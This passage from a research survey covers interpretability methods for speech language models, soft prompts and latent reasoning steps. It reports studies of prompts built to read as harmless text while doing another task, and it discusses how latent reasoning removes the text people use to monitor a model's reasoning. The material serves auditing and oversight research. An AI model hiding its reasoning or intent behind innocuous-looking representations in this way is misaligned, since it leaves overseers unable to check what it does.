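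*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models trained on sequences that switch between text and speech units within a sentence. For example, "the monkey climbed" might appear as text, the next few words as speech units, and "tree" as text again. Building these sequences requires transcripts with the timing of each word, but each word appears in only one form, so the models never see a recording next to its own transcript. They learn only to predict the next token.

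The researchers wrote 282 short prompts with one clear completion, such as "The capital of France is", and had a speech synthesiser read them out. A speech recogniser then marked where each word began and ended. The median word covered six speech tokens.

How often the logit lens finds the right word depends heavily on which positions are counted. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model (which the paper calls "official" because an earlier project had released it), the right word was among the lens's top ten at some position and layer for 62% of words. This fell to 34% when only the last position of each word was counted, and to 9% when only the first was. In the layers where a word was readable at all, it was usually readable at only one or two positions.

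The low score at the first position also suggests that the model recognises words from their sound rather than predicting them from the preceding words, which it could do as soon as each word began. Some errors also support this. For a recording of the single word "lime", the lens first returned "lie" and then "line", and "Pakistan" began as "pack".

### From speech units to text and back

Sternberg and colleagues also measured how the logit lens divides its probability between the two parts of the vocabulary. For each spoken word w, they added up the probabilities of all text tokens at each position i and took the highest sum within the word:

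s_text(w) = maxᵢ Σ pᵢ(v), summed over all text tokens v

They did the same for speech units. In the official Llama model, speech units dominate up to layer 2, text tokens dominate from there to about layer 25, and speech units return in the last few layers. For written input, text tokens dominate throughout.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because text tokens greatly outnumber speech units. In a vocabulary with 100,000 text tokens and 500 speech units, a lens that gave every token the same probability would put 99.5% of the total probability on text. So if the logit lens worked badly in the middle layers, the result could look like a switch to text. The researchers repeated the measurement with only the 200 highest-ranked tokens and found the same pattern. This removes the effect of many tiny probabilities, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because 200 tokens drawn at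 random from this vocabulary would include only about one speech unit.

A better test is whether the text matches the spoken words, measured mainly by cumulative recall@k. A word counts as recovered by layer L if its first token is among the top k at any of the word's positions, in any layer up to L.

This measure gives each word many chances. With six positions and 28 layers, there are 168 readings. If each reading at k = 10 consisted of random picks from a list of 10,000 words, the probability of finding the right word at least once would be

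1 − (1 − 10/10,000)¹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.15

The researchers therefore drew 20 control words for each spoken word, all about as common in ordinary text as the spoken word, and scored them the same way. This accounts for the number of chances a word has to match and for any tendency of a lens to return common words. The control words scored much lower with all three reading methods.

The control excludes every word that occurs in the evaluation, and the prompts cover a narrow set of topics such as colours, months and capital cities. It therefore cannot show whether a method tends to return "capital" for any prompt of this kind. Scoring each recording against the words of a different prompt would reveal such a tendency.

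Recall is highest in the later middle layers and drops sharply near the output, which fits the switch back to speech units. Of the words that reached the top ten, only 38% stayed there for five or more layers, and 17% for ten or more.

The middle layers also contain predictions of the next word. For the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the logit lens returned "London", which was not in the audio. At the last word of each prompt, the correct answer was among the lens's top ten results 42% of the time in the official model. There was no consistent order between transcribing a word and predicting the next one.

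### Three ways of reading the same model

Sternberg and colleagues compared the logit lens with linear probes and with their own variant of LatentLens. The original LatentLens, which found readable content in most image patches, stores individual occurrences of words and searches across layers. The variant instead averages the hidden states of all occurrences of a word to get one vector per word at each layer, and compares each speech state only with the averages from its own layer.

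The word bank also contains only the words in the evaluation plus random distractors, so the right answer is always available. The variant cannot return a phrase that shows how a word is used, and it cannot detect whether speech at one layer resembles text from another, as happens with image patches.

The probes received the most supervision. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 5 million speech positions with known words from the People's Speech collection. The table shows the percentage of current words that each method recovered at k = 10 in the official Llama model. The natural speech consists of 2,100 recordings from seven collections. Control-word scores are in brackets where the paper lists them by dataset.

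| Method | Synthesised prompts | Natural speech |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9 | 71.7 |
| LatentLens variant | 68.1 (14.8) | 40.3 (6.3) |
| Linear probe | 87.7 (9.3) | 89.4 (8.2) |

The probes unsurprisingly did best, because they can use any direction in the hidden state that helps tell words apart. Their scores show that the word is present in some form. The other two methods had no training on speech, so their results are better evidence of whether that form resembles text.

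The LatentLens variant beats the logit lens on the synthesised prompts but does much worse on natural speech. This pattern is probably not specific to one model, since in all three models the researchers tested this way, the logit lens gained 8 to 10 points on natural speech and the LatentLens variant lost 15 to 28.

Natural voices do not seem to cause the low scores. The variant recovered 76% of words on VCTK and 68% on Flickr8k, both collections of natural speech, which is at least as high a share as on the synthesised prompts. Neither collection was in the listed training data, so familiar recordings do not explain the good scores. The worst results, 26% and 25%, came from parliamentary speeches and spoken Wikipedia articles.

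The size of the word bank may explain much of this. Natural speech contains many more different words than 282 simple prompts, so a bank built from the words in the evaluation has more entries that could push the right one out of the top ten. The control words also scored less than half as well on natural speech, as expected with a larger bank. But the variant's advantage over the control was larger on natural speech, where it recovered 6.4 times as many words, compared with 4.6 times as many on the prompts. The logit lens always searches the same vocabulary, so this problem would not affect it.

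The scores for the next word also fit. On the synthesised prompts, the LatentLens variant recovered 41% of next words and the trained probe only 31%. On natural speech, the probe recovered 57% and the variant 20%. It would be odd for an untrained method to beat a trained one by so much unless its list of possible answers was shorter. (The probe may also have coped badly with the unusual prompts.)

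Averaging could be a second cause of the reversal. A word in a long, specialised sentence may have a hidden state far from the word's average over ordinary web text, while words in simple sentences should stay closer to their averages. Running the variant with one fixed bank for all collections would show how much of the reversal comes from the bank, and replacing the averages with individual occurrences would test whether averaging contributes.

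### What training produces the effect

Sternberg and colleagues trained seven more versions of the Llama model to find out which parts of the training matter. They varied whether the model started from a pretrained text model or from random weights, and how much of the training data mixed speech and text within a sequence. The table shows how many current words the logit lens recovered at k = 10.

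| Starting weights | Training data | Words recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | 1/3 interleaved (official) | 61.9 |
| Text model | 1/3 interleaved (retrained) | 48.8 |
| Text model | 2/3 interleaved | 49.1 |
| Text model | 5/6 interleaved | 2.7 |
| Text model | Speech and text, kept separate | 3.8 |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2 |
| Random | 1/3 interleaved | 2.2 |
| Random | Speech and text, kept separate | 5.8 |

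Interleaving speech with text and pretraining on text are evidently both necessary. Text pretraining gives the model a way to represent the content of a phrase. Interleaving then trains it to connect speech to that representation, because continuing a spoken phrase in text requires information about what was said.

The collapse at 5/6 is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that so much interleaving leaves too little pure speech and pure text, or shifts the training data too far from what the model had already learned. They report only one model at this level, and two models with the same 1/3 recipe differ by 13 points, so the run is worth repeating.

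This comparison used only the logit lens, because it takes less compute and the three methods had agreed on the main models. But all of those models showed the effect clearly, so the 5/6 model might still encode spoken words in directions that the unembedding matrix does not pick up. The 2.7% result shows that the words are not in the form of output tokens, and a probe could check whether they are missing altogether.

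Models with more readable words in their hidden states also scored higher on a spoken test of factual knowledge. The test compared the probabilities each model assigned to a true statement and a false one, such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and the same sentence with "red". Across models, the rank correlation between the test score and the recovery of current words was 0.70 (p = 0.005). For next words it was 0.65.

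This correlation does not show that internal transcription helps a model recall facts. Text pretraining could produce the correlation on its own, because it teaches a model facts and is also necessary for the transcription. Sternberg and colleagues say they did not test for a causal link. Such a test would require strengthening or removing the transcription in one model and measuring its factual recall again.

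Multilingual models are a useful comparison because they often seem to pass through English when they translate. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to track the probability of the right word in 13 languages while three models translated. When Llama 3.1 translated from English to Chinese, English dominated until the final layers. Chinese-LLaMA-2, which its developers had adapted with large amounts of Chinese text, favoured Chinese in most layers. Aya-23, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, activated several languages, including Japanese, in layers 20–27, but English remained the strongest.

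English is the source language in this example, so some of the English readings may just reflect the input. Still, the differences between the models suggest that the language in the middle layers depends on which language is most common in a model's training data. Scripts may follow a similar pattern, since *The Latin Substrate* reports readable fragments of romanised words in late layers. Speech models that start from a text model seem to fit this pattern too, with text as the format they were trained on first.

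### Speech models as transcription pipelines

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asked whether models that take continuous audio behave like a speech recogniser followed by a language model. He compared each speech model with a pipeline that combined the recogniser Whisper with the same underlying language model. Using the same language model matters because two different ones would disagree on some questions even if they received identical text.

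Ultravox and its matching pipeline gave very similar answers. When sorting news stories into four topics, they agreed with a kappa of 0.93. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was lower on questions about sentiment (0.75) and common sense (0.78). Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own pipeline, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85.

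Billa then used the logit lens to look for a transcript inside the two models. He took the top token at each position and calculated bag-of-tokens precision, the fraction of these tokens that appear anywhere in the true transcript.

| Layer | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| 24 | 0.149 | 0.135 |
| 28 | 0.174 | 0.226 |
| 31 | 0.342 | 0.218 |

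In both models, text appears mainly in the last third of the network. The measure ignores word order and has no control for frequent words, so a lens that kept returning "the" would get some credit. The two columns are also not strictly comparable, because Billa read only the audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio.

The readings may not be an exact transcript either. For a recording that mentions the House of Commons on 27 April 1992, Ultravox's last layer gave "the House of Commons in July". Billa calls such results paraphrases. They could also be guesses about the next word, since the last layer is used to predict the next token. After processing "Commons", the model might well predict a date and get the month wrong.

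A probe trained to recover the characters of the transcript scored 0.50 at the first layer of Qwen2-Audio and 0.29 at the last, where the score is one minus the error rate. In Ultravox, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.20. By this measure, Qwen2-Audio has more readable text, and most of that text is present before the language model does any processing. The logit lens and the probe therefore lead to different conclusions about which model is more text-like and where the text comes from.

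To test whether the text from the logit lens is enough to explain Ultravox's answers, Billa gave the last layer's text to a separate copy of Ultravox's language model. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (kappa 0.94), but a few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. The copy was much less accurate than Ultravox on sentiment (51% compared with 84%) and commonsense questions (33% compared with 67%). Ultravox therefore has information about what was said that the logit lens does not recover.

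The causal test used LEACE, which removes from a hidden state the information a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen label. Billa used it to remove 159 dimensions that predict the first word of the utterance, at nine layers at once. For comparison, he removed 159 random dimensions and, separately, two dimensions that predict pitch and energy (roughly, loudness). The table shows Ultravox's accuracy in percent, with chance accuracy in the heading.

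| Removed | Topic (25) | Sentiment (50) | Commonsense (20) | Emotion (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 40.8 |
| Word information | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Random dimensions | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 18.9 |
| Pitch and energy | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.7 |

Qwen2-Audio also fell to zero on every task. Billa concludes that both models need their internal text to do the tasks.

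Losing the transcript alone probably does not explain the scores of zero, because the model could still guess, and guessing would give about 50% on sentiment. A score of zero means that the model no longer produced usable answers. The erasure stayed active while the model was writing, so it probably removed information that the model needs to produce any word, even one unrelated to the audio.

The random control does not rule this out. In a state with about 4,096 dimensions, 159 random dimensions contain about 4% of the variation on average, while those that predict words may contain much more. Erasing word information only at the audio positions would be a fairer test. A more precise test would apply the France and Italy swap described earlier to the states for the spoken country names. For now, there is good evidence that words are readable in these models and that Ultravox often behaves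 like a pipeline, but only weak evidence that it uses the readable words to answer.

### Emotion and tone of voice

Many properties of a voice don't appear as words in a transcript. Researchers can look for them with a vocabulary projection by asking the model about them. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) gave three audio models prompts such as "The speaker's emotion is" and applied the logit lens at the word "is". At each layer, they checked whether the right label scored higher than the other labels. They tested gender, spoken language, emotion and animal sounds, with 500 recordings for each.

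The models could usually identify the language (89–92% accuracy), but their accuracy on emotion ranged from 34% to 64%. Emotion also tended to become readable in later layers than the other information. When a model got a recording wrong, the correct label had often scored highest in the middle layers but not in later ones.

Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers damage information the model already had. But some of the decline follows from how they divided the recordings. The final score for the wrong answers is zero by definition, so any success at an earlier layer has to disappear. To test whether the earlier readings were useful, they took the state from the layer where the right label did best among the failures and added it back five layers later. On animal sounds in DeSTA2, the weakest case, this improved accuracy by 16.3% in relative terms and worked better than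 using random layers. DeSTA2 had identified only about 19% of the animals, so the gain is probably around 3 percentage points.

All of these readings come from the last text position, after the question, rather than from the audio positions. Blocking that position from attending to the audio lowered accuracy in most cases. The model therefore seems to retrieve the attribute from the audio when it answers, and reading only the last position doesn't show how the model represents emotion before the question. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also reads the last position, but it counts a layer as correct if the layer's top three tokens include the model's own final choice. This measures how early the model reaches its answer, not how accurately that answer describes the speaker.

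The hidden states retain information about pitch that word-based logit lens readings would not reveal. Billa trained linear probes to predict pitch from the hidden states. The share of variation in pitch that the probes explained fell from 37% at the first layer to 31% at the last in Ultravox, and from 63% to 48% in Qwen2-Audio.

It is less clear whether the models use it. Removing pitch and energy reduced Ultravox's accuracy on emotion by only 3 points, which Billa takes as evidence that the model has the information but hardly uses it. The same edit lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy by 18 points, and he suggests that this model does use some of the information. However, removing random dimensions lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy by 24 points, so the drop may just show that emotion recognition is easy to disrupt. Billa advises caution about the emotion results.

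Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Like Humans?*, tested whether models share people's tendency to find some invented words, such as "bouba", round and others, such as "kiki", pointed. The researchers played 536 invented words to eight models and asked for ratings. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, where the highest correlation that the consistency of the human ratings allowed was 0.84. Human ratings depend most on spectral tilt, which describes how a sound's energy is spread between low and high frequencies. None of the models' ratings followed spectral tilt closely.

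The logit lens, applied at each layer of Qwen3-Omni, showed none of the rating digits 1 to 7 standing out in the first 90% of the network. In the last few layers, the ratings for pictures of shapes separated into low and high, as they do for people, while the ratings for sounds barely separated. This shows that the model's answers do not reflect the difference between the sounds. Its earlier states could still contain that difference, because there is no reason for a representation of roundness to resemble a digit before the model has to choose one. Probing those states for spectral tilt would be more informative.

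### Timing

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the logit lens to three full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time. It uses audio tokens as labels and measures, at each moment, the probabilities a hidden state gives to the user's next sound and to the model's own output. Because the labels come from the recording, no one has to describe the hidden state in words.

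In PersonaPlex, the middle layers predict the user's speech while the user is talking and switch to the model's own speech when it replies. The same pattern appears in text tokens: when the user had said "their" and was about to say "pros and cons", the lens returned "own" and "pro". The final layers differ because the model has to produce output at every moment, and its output while listening is mostly silence.

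When a user interrupted, the middle layers took about 0.6 seconds to switch back to listening. To test how this delay affected answers, the researchers interrupted the models with questions whose first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?". PersonaPlex answered 49% of these correctly when it had been silent beforehand and 28% when it had been speaking. The share of its answers that mentioned the first word fell from 74% to 40%.

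Chang and colleagues then tested whether changing the internal state would help. They used the lens scores to sort moments into listening and speaking, then subtracted the average speaking state from the average listening state. They added this difference to one layer for the first three time steps of an interruption. In PersonaPlex, correct answers rose from 28% to 45%, and mentions of the first word rose from 40% to 72%. In Moshi, correct answers rose from 22% to 34%, and mentions of the first word rose from 29% to 64%.

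This is the best causal evidence among these speech studies, because the edit is based on the reading and changes the behaviour that the reading predicts. The main comparison does not include a random vector of the same length, so any disruption of the model's speech might produce part of the benefit. The third model, Raon, answered 17% correctly with the edit, compared with 10% when it was never interrupted. The standard errors are about 3 points, so this difference may be noise, but it could also mean that the added vector does more than restore normal listening.

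## Soft prompts and latent reasoning steps: inputs with no word behind them

Soft prompts and latent reasoning steps are vectors that a language model receives in place of token embeddings, but that do not come from tokens. They also have no picture or recording to check a label against. A soft prompt is a short series of input vectors trained to make a frozen model perform some task. A latent reasoning step is a vector that a model computes and then takes as its next input, in place of a written word.

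### The words nearest to a soft prompt

Prompt tuning puts L trainable vectors, p, in front of the embeddings of the ordinary input x. Gradient descent then adjusts only these vectors:

p* = the p that minimises the average of loss(M(p + x), y)

Here M is the frozen model, y is the correct output, and the plus sign means that one sequence follows the other. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) found that with a large enough model, prompt tuning works about as well as retraining the whole network. For models with over a billion parameters, the prompt adds less than 0.01% to the parameter count.

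They also read their prompts with what amounts to EmbeddingLens, by finding the five tokens nearest to each vector. The five were usually related. One vector's neighbours were "Technology", "technologies" and other forms of the same word, and another's included "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Random vectors from the embedding space showed no such clusters. Words like "science" and "engineering" came up often in prompts for a question set where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science. But the words did not form an instruction when read in order, and in long prompts several vectors often had the same neighbours.

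Some of this may come from where training started. Lester and colleagues initialised their prompts in three ways, two of which start from the embeddings of real tokens. A vector that starts at "technology" and hardly moves will still have "technologies" as a neighbour. The randomly initialised vectors do not control for this, but measuring each vector's neighbours before training as well would.

When a vector started as the name of one of the task's output classes, that name was often still among its neighbours after training, which is unsurprising. But the class names also turned up in prompts that had started from random vectors or unrelated common words, so training evidently put them there.

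### Prompts that read as unrelated text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether a prompt could solve one task while its nearest words described another. They added a second term to the training objective:

ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ · |p − e(t)|² / L

The first term is the ordinary task loss. The second term contains e(t), the sequence of embeddings of a chosen text t with L tokens, and γ, which sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards that text. They used γ = 0.01 and started each prompt at e(t).

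The experiments used GPT-2 Large on five kinds of text classification. The chosen text t was either one of 32 instructions for other tasks or one of 30 random sentences from a large text collection. Each finished prompt was read by taking the token with the highest inner product at every position. The overlap in the table is an F1 score, which is 100% when the reading and the chosen text contain the same words.

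| Task | Accuracy, free prompt (%) | Accuracy, pulled prompt (%) | Relative loss (%) | Overlap with chosen text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

A prompt can read almost word for word as an irrelevant text and lose very little accuracy. One prompt that sorted news stories by topic read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, and another that rated film reviews read as a line of code. Pulling the prompt towards a correct description of its task did no better, with an average relative loss in accuracy of 1.6%, compared with 1.4% for the irrelevant texts.

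The effect was stronger in larger models. On the two-class film reviews, the loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. The effect was weaker in very short prompts, where four vectors could not both solve the task and stay near the chosen words.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that every token is the nearest one for a whole region of vectors, and that a deep network can respond very differently to vectors within the same region. By a rough count, a reading keeps only a small fraction of the information the prompt could hold. Fourteen vectors in GPT-2 Large contain 14 × 1,280 = 17,920 numbers, which have room for about 287,000 bits even at 16 bits per number. Choosing 14 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most 14 × log₂ 50,000, or about 219 bits, which is less than a thousandth as much.

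However, where a prompt departed from its chosen text, the new word sometimes fitted the task. In a prompt for film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and the prompt's accuracy was 53.6% rather than 51.2%. In a prompt for news topics, "and" became "Category". This agrees with the class names that Lester and colleagues found. The nearest words can contain information about the task, but a reader can't tell which of them do.

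These prompts were built to mislead, so the experiment does not show that ordinary prompts mislead as much. It does show that the nearest words cannot be used to certify a prompt from someone else. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants and publishes its nearest words, which look harmless even though the prompt discriminates against a minority.

A simple way to check any reading is to feed the model the words instead of the vectors. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that this loses the entire gain from the soft prompt, so whatever made the prompt work was in the part of the vectors that the nearest tokens leave out.

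Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, give a different reason for doubt. They found that soft prompts lie in regions of the embedding space separate from those of natural language, so comparing the two directly may be misleading. Keeping the prompts close to word embeddings during training, as the second term in the objective above does, did not make them easier to interpret.

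### A soft prompt with a known meaning

Readings of a soft prompt are easier to evaluate when its meaning is known. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a research post about one model, Gemma 3 4B, creates such prompts by training them to imitate a written instruction. Four vectors trained to imitate "Be concise." closed 97% of the gap between the model's behaviour with and without the instruction, measured by KL divergence.

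A good reading of these vectors should return "concise" or "brief". The nearest tokens were instead "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of about 0.09. This is about what chance would produce. In Gemma's 2,560 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. The best of roughly 262,000 random vectors would score about 4.5 times that, which is again 0.09. (Real embeddings are not independent random vectors, so this is only a guide.)

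The post then trains the soft prompt to fill the blank in phrases such as "Be ___." and "You should ___." instead of placing it before the user's message. Trained this way, the soft prompt closed 99% of the gap. When asked what it meant, the model gave "Be concise." as one of its answers. For the ordinary soft prompt, the answers had included "Rewrite." and a confused sentence about summarising an instruction.

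The hidden states also changed. A sparse autoencoder found 532 active directions at layer 17 for the written instruction. The ordinary soft prompt shared 5 of them, and the one trained inside phrases shared 36, including some related to brevity. That is still a small share, and the evidence covers only two written instructions and one target without a written form, a change in the model's persona. For that target, the descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" but also characters that do not exist.

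Training a prompt inside phrases also gives no protection against a hostile developer, who could choose a different method. But prompts trained this way would be a good test case for LatentLens, although no one seems to have published such a test. Researchers could take soft prompts that imitate known instructions, read them at every layer and check whether the stored phrases have the right meaning. LatentLens may well fail on ordinary soft prompts. At layer 17, the autoencoder's error on the ordinary "concise" prompt was about 50 times its error on random tokens, which suggests that the state doesn't resemble any text.

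### Coconut and CODI

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. The model turns its final hidden state into a word, and the embedding of that word becomes its next input. Latent reasoning skips the word. If h is the final-layer hidden state at the current position, the next input is:

- the embedding of the chosen token, in written reasoning
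- h itself, in Coconut
- MLP(h), in CODI, where MLP is a small two-layer network

Coconut starts training as a model that reasons in writing. Training then replaces one written step after another with latent steps until none of the writing is left. CODI uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The same network learns to solve problems in writing and with latent steps, and training pulls the hidden state just before the latent version's answer towards its counterpart in the written version. (Huginn and Ouro, covered in the next section, instead reason by repeating layers.)

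Latent reasoning steps save a lot of output, but they also remove the text people use to monitor a model's reasoning. Vocabulary projection is a natural substitute because h has already passed through every layer, so projecting it gives the exact ranking of tokens the model would have used if it had written a word at that point. In CODI, a small network then alters the vector, so the projection describes the model's output but not exactly its next input.

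### Whether the model needs its latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether the latent steps contained anything worth interpreting. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent steps, on three tasks. GSM8k-Aug has arithmetic word problems. PrOntoQA and ProsQA give statements about invented categories, such as "Every bompus is a wumpus", and ask which category something belongs to.

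The early-stopping test ended the reasoning after zero to five steps and made the model answer. The table shows the average percentage of its reasoning each model needed before its answer stopped changing.

| Base model | Task | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GSM8k-Aug | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
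| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the two logic tasks, the models almost always gave the same answer with or without latent steps. In a second test, replacing each latent step with its average over many problems changed accuracy on these tasks by at most 0.2 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on arithmetic by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

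This is surprising because Coconut scored 98% on ProsQA with GPT-2, while a model trained to answer directly scored 76%. But the direct model was not trained on the worked solutions that Coconut uses. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer directly, reason in writing or use latent steps, so that all three modes had the same training data. The GPT-2 model then scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with and without Coconut's latent steps. The improvement therefore came from learning from worked solutions rather than from the extra computation at test time.

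The same experiment complicates the result on arithmetic. The GPT-2 model scored 22.1% with Coconut's latent steps, 22.4% when it answered directly and 41.3% with written reasoning. So a model trained only to use latent steps depends on them, but one that also learns to answer directly can do about as well without them. CODI's steps raised the GPT-2 version's score by 5.9 points and lowered the Llama version's by 2.4, although an earlier study by Cywiński and colleagues had found a gain of 4.9 points for the Llama version.

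### Finding a worked solution in the hidden states

The rest of their study uses only the arithmetic problems. One of them concerns Carmen, who takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the question is how long she spends on them. The worked solution is:

10 × 3 = 30
5 × 8 = 40
30 + 40 = 70

The GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly. The table lists the numbers from this solution that appear among the top three tokens at each state. State 0 comes from the marker that opens the reasoning, and the others come from the six latent steps.

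| State | Numbers from the solution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 10 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 5, 8 |
| 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 70 |

The model seems to collect two numbers and multiply them, do the same with the other pair, and then add the results. The 30 reappears just before the sum.

To look for such patterns in over 1,000 problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards through a known solution.

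1. Check that the final answer is among the top ten tokens at the answer position.
2. Look for the numbers that produce it among the top ten tokens at earlier states.
3. Repeat this for each of those numbers, and accept the solution only if every number comes before the result it helps to produce.

The search ignores plus and times signs because these rarely appear in the readings. In one version, the search can use numbers from the question even if they do not appear in a hidden state.

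In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the search found the original worked solution for 54% of correctly answered problems. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions also counted, and to 93% when the model could take numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65–71% with those numbers but only 8–17% without them. Their hidden states mostly contain intermediate results such as 30 and 40, rather than numbers from the question such as 10, 3, 5 and 8.

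The search sometimes fails for harmless reasons. In a problem about crabs, the worked solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. Coconut evidently added all three numbers at once, so 76 never appeared. The search also has trouble with percentages and with numbers that take up several tokens. It finds longer solutions less often. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones. This could be a limit of the model, the search or both.

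To estimate how often the search would find a solution by chance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran it with solutions from other problems that had the same number of steps. They drew five solutions for each problem, and the search found at least one of them only 2–8% of the time.

This baseline is probably too low. The published algorithm immediately rejects a solution if its final answer is not in the top ten at the answer position. For a correctly answered problem, the true solution always passes this check, while a solution with a different answer usually fails. The numbers in a borrowed solution are also unlikely to appear in the question. A fairer control would keep the question and the answer but pair the numbers wrongly. For Carmen's puzzle, this could mean searching for 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15. If 80 and 15 appeared nearly as often as 30 and 40, the readings would show only that the model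 had computed various products of the numbers in the question.

The first check also affects the comparison with wrong answers. The search found a valid solution in 24–36% of incorrectly answered problems, far less often than in correctly answered ones. But the right answer was in the top ten at the answer position in only 46.5–56% of the incorrectly answered problems, so about half of them failed before the search examined any latent steps. Among the rest, the search must have found a solution in 43–77% of cases. The latent steps may therefore differ less between right and wrong answers than the overall success rates suggest.

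In one problem that the model got wrong, a child receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The model correctly computed 40, then apparently added it to 100 and answered 140. The right answer, 60, was sixth in the ranking. The output alone would not show that the multiplication was correct and the mistake came afterwards.

### Checking a reading by changing the question

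The backward search needs a known solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, builds a solution from the readings and then tests it. It treats the highest-ranked whole number at a latent step as the result of a calculation and lists the calculations that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the result changes accordingly. For example, if a state in Carmen's puzzle encodes 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 6 should change the result from 30 to 60.

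In one of their problems, a boy has 22 medals and his friend has 5 fewer. A latent step gave 17, which could be 22 − 5 or, using another number in the question, 5 + 22 − 10. The top-ten list alone could not show which calculation was right. They tried three changes for each, and the reading followed the first calculation all three times but the second only once, so the method selected the first.

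They applied this to 460 problems in which every number was unique and fitted into a single token. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they found a fully verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% when it had to pass all three. The stricter figures are more meaningful, since the wrong calculation for the medals also passed once. The rates for incorrect answers were much lower, by up to 62 percentage points. The rates for the Llama version of Coconut were up to 49 points lower than for the GPT-2 version, so a larger base model can be harder to read.

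This is much better evidence than a match in a list of ten tokens, because a coincidental match would not change to fit the new numbers. It shows that the hidden state depends on the question as the calculation predicts, but not that the model uses the state to reach its answer, since changing the question changes everything that follows. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make the same reservation. They also point out that both models learned from worked solutions, and that a model that developed latent reasoning without them might be much harder to read.

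LatentLens could help identify what vocabulary projection misses in latent reasoning steps, such as operators and long numbers. CODI would be convenient to try first because the same network also learns to write out its reasoning. Its hidden states for written steps could serve as reference vectors, and the nearest neighbour of a latent step might then be a whole equation, such as "10 × 3 = 30".

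### Editing the latent steps

Causal tests change the latent steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent step at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI and counted how often the answer changed. Zeroing a step changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models on arithmetic problems, but mostly less than 10% on commonsense questions. The steps that mattered most were often in the middle. Zeroing can itself disrupt the model, but most answers stayed the same when a single step was zeroed.

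Li and colleagues also measured how strongly an edit at one step affects the prediction read from each later step. The influence mostly passed from one step to the next in written reasoning, but often skipped steps in latent reasoning. In Coconut, it frequently went from an early step straight to the last. This is compatible with Carmen's puzzle, where the 30 is used only in the final sum and not to compute the 40.

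In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reach a harsher conclusion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they gave a model the reasoning it had produced for a different question, using both written reasoning and Coconut's latent steps.

| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, own → swapped (%) | Accuracy with Coconut, own → swapped (%) | Answers changed, written / Coconut (%) |
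|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 60.9 → 61.0 | 52.8 / 17.9 |
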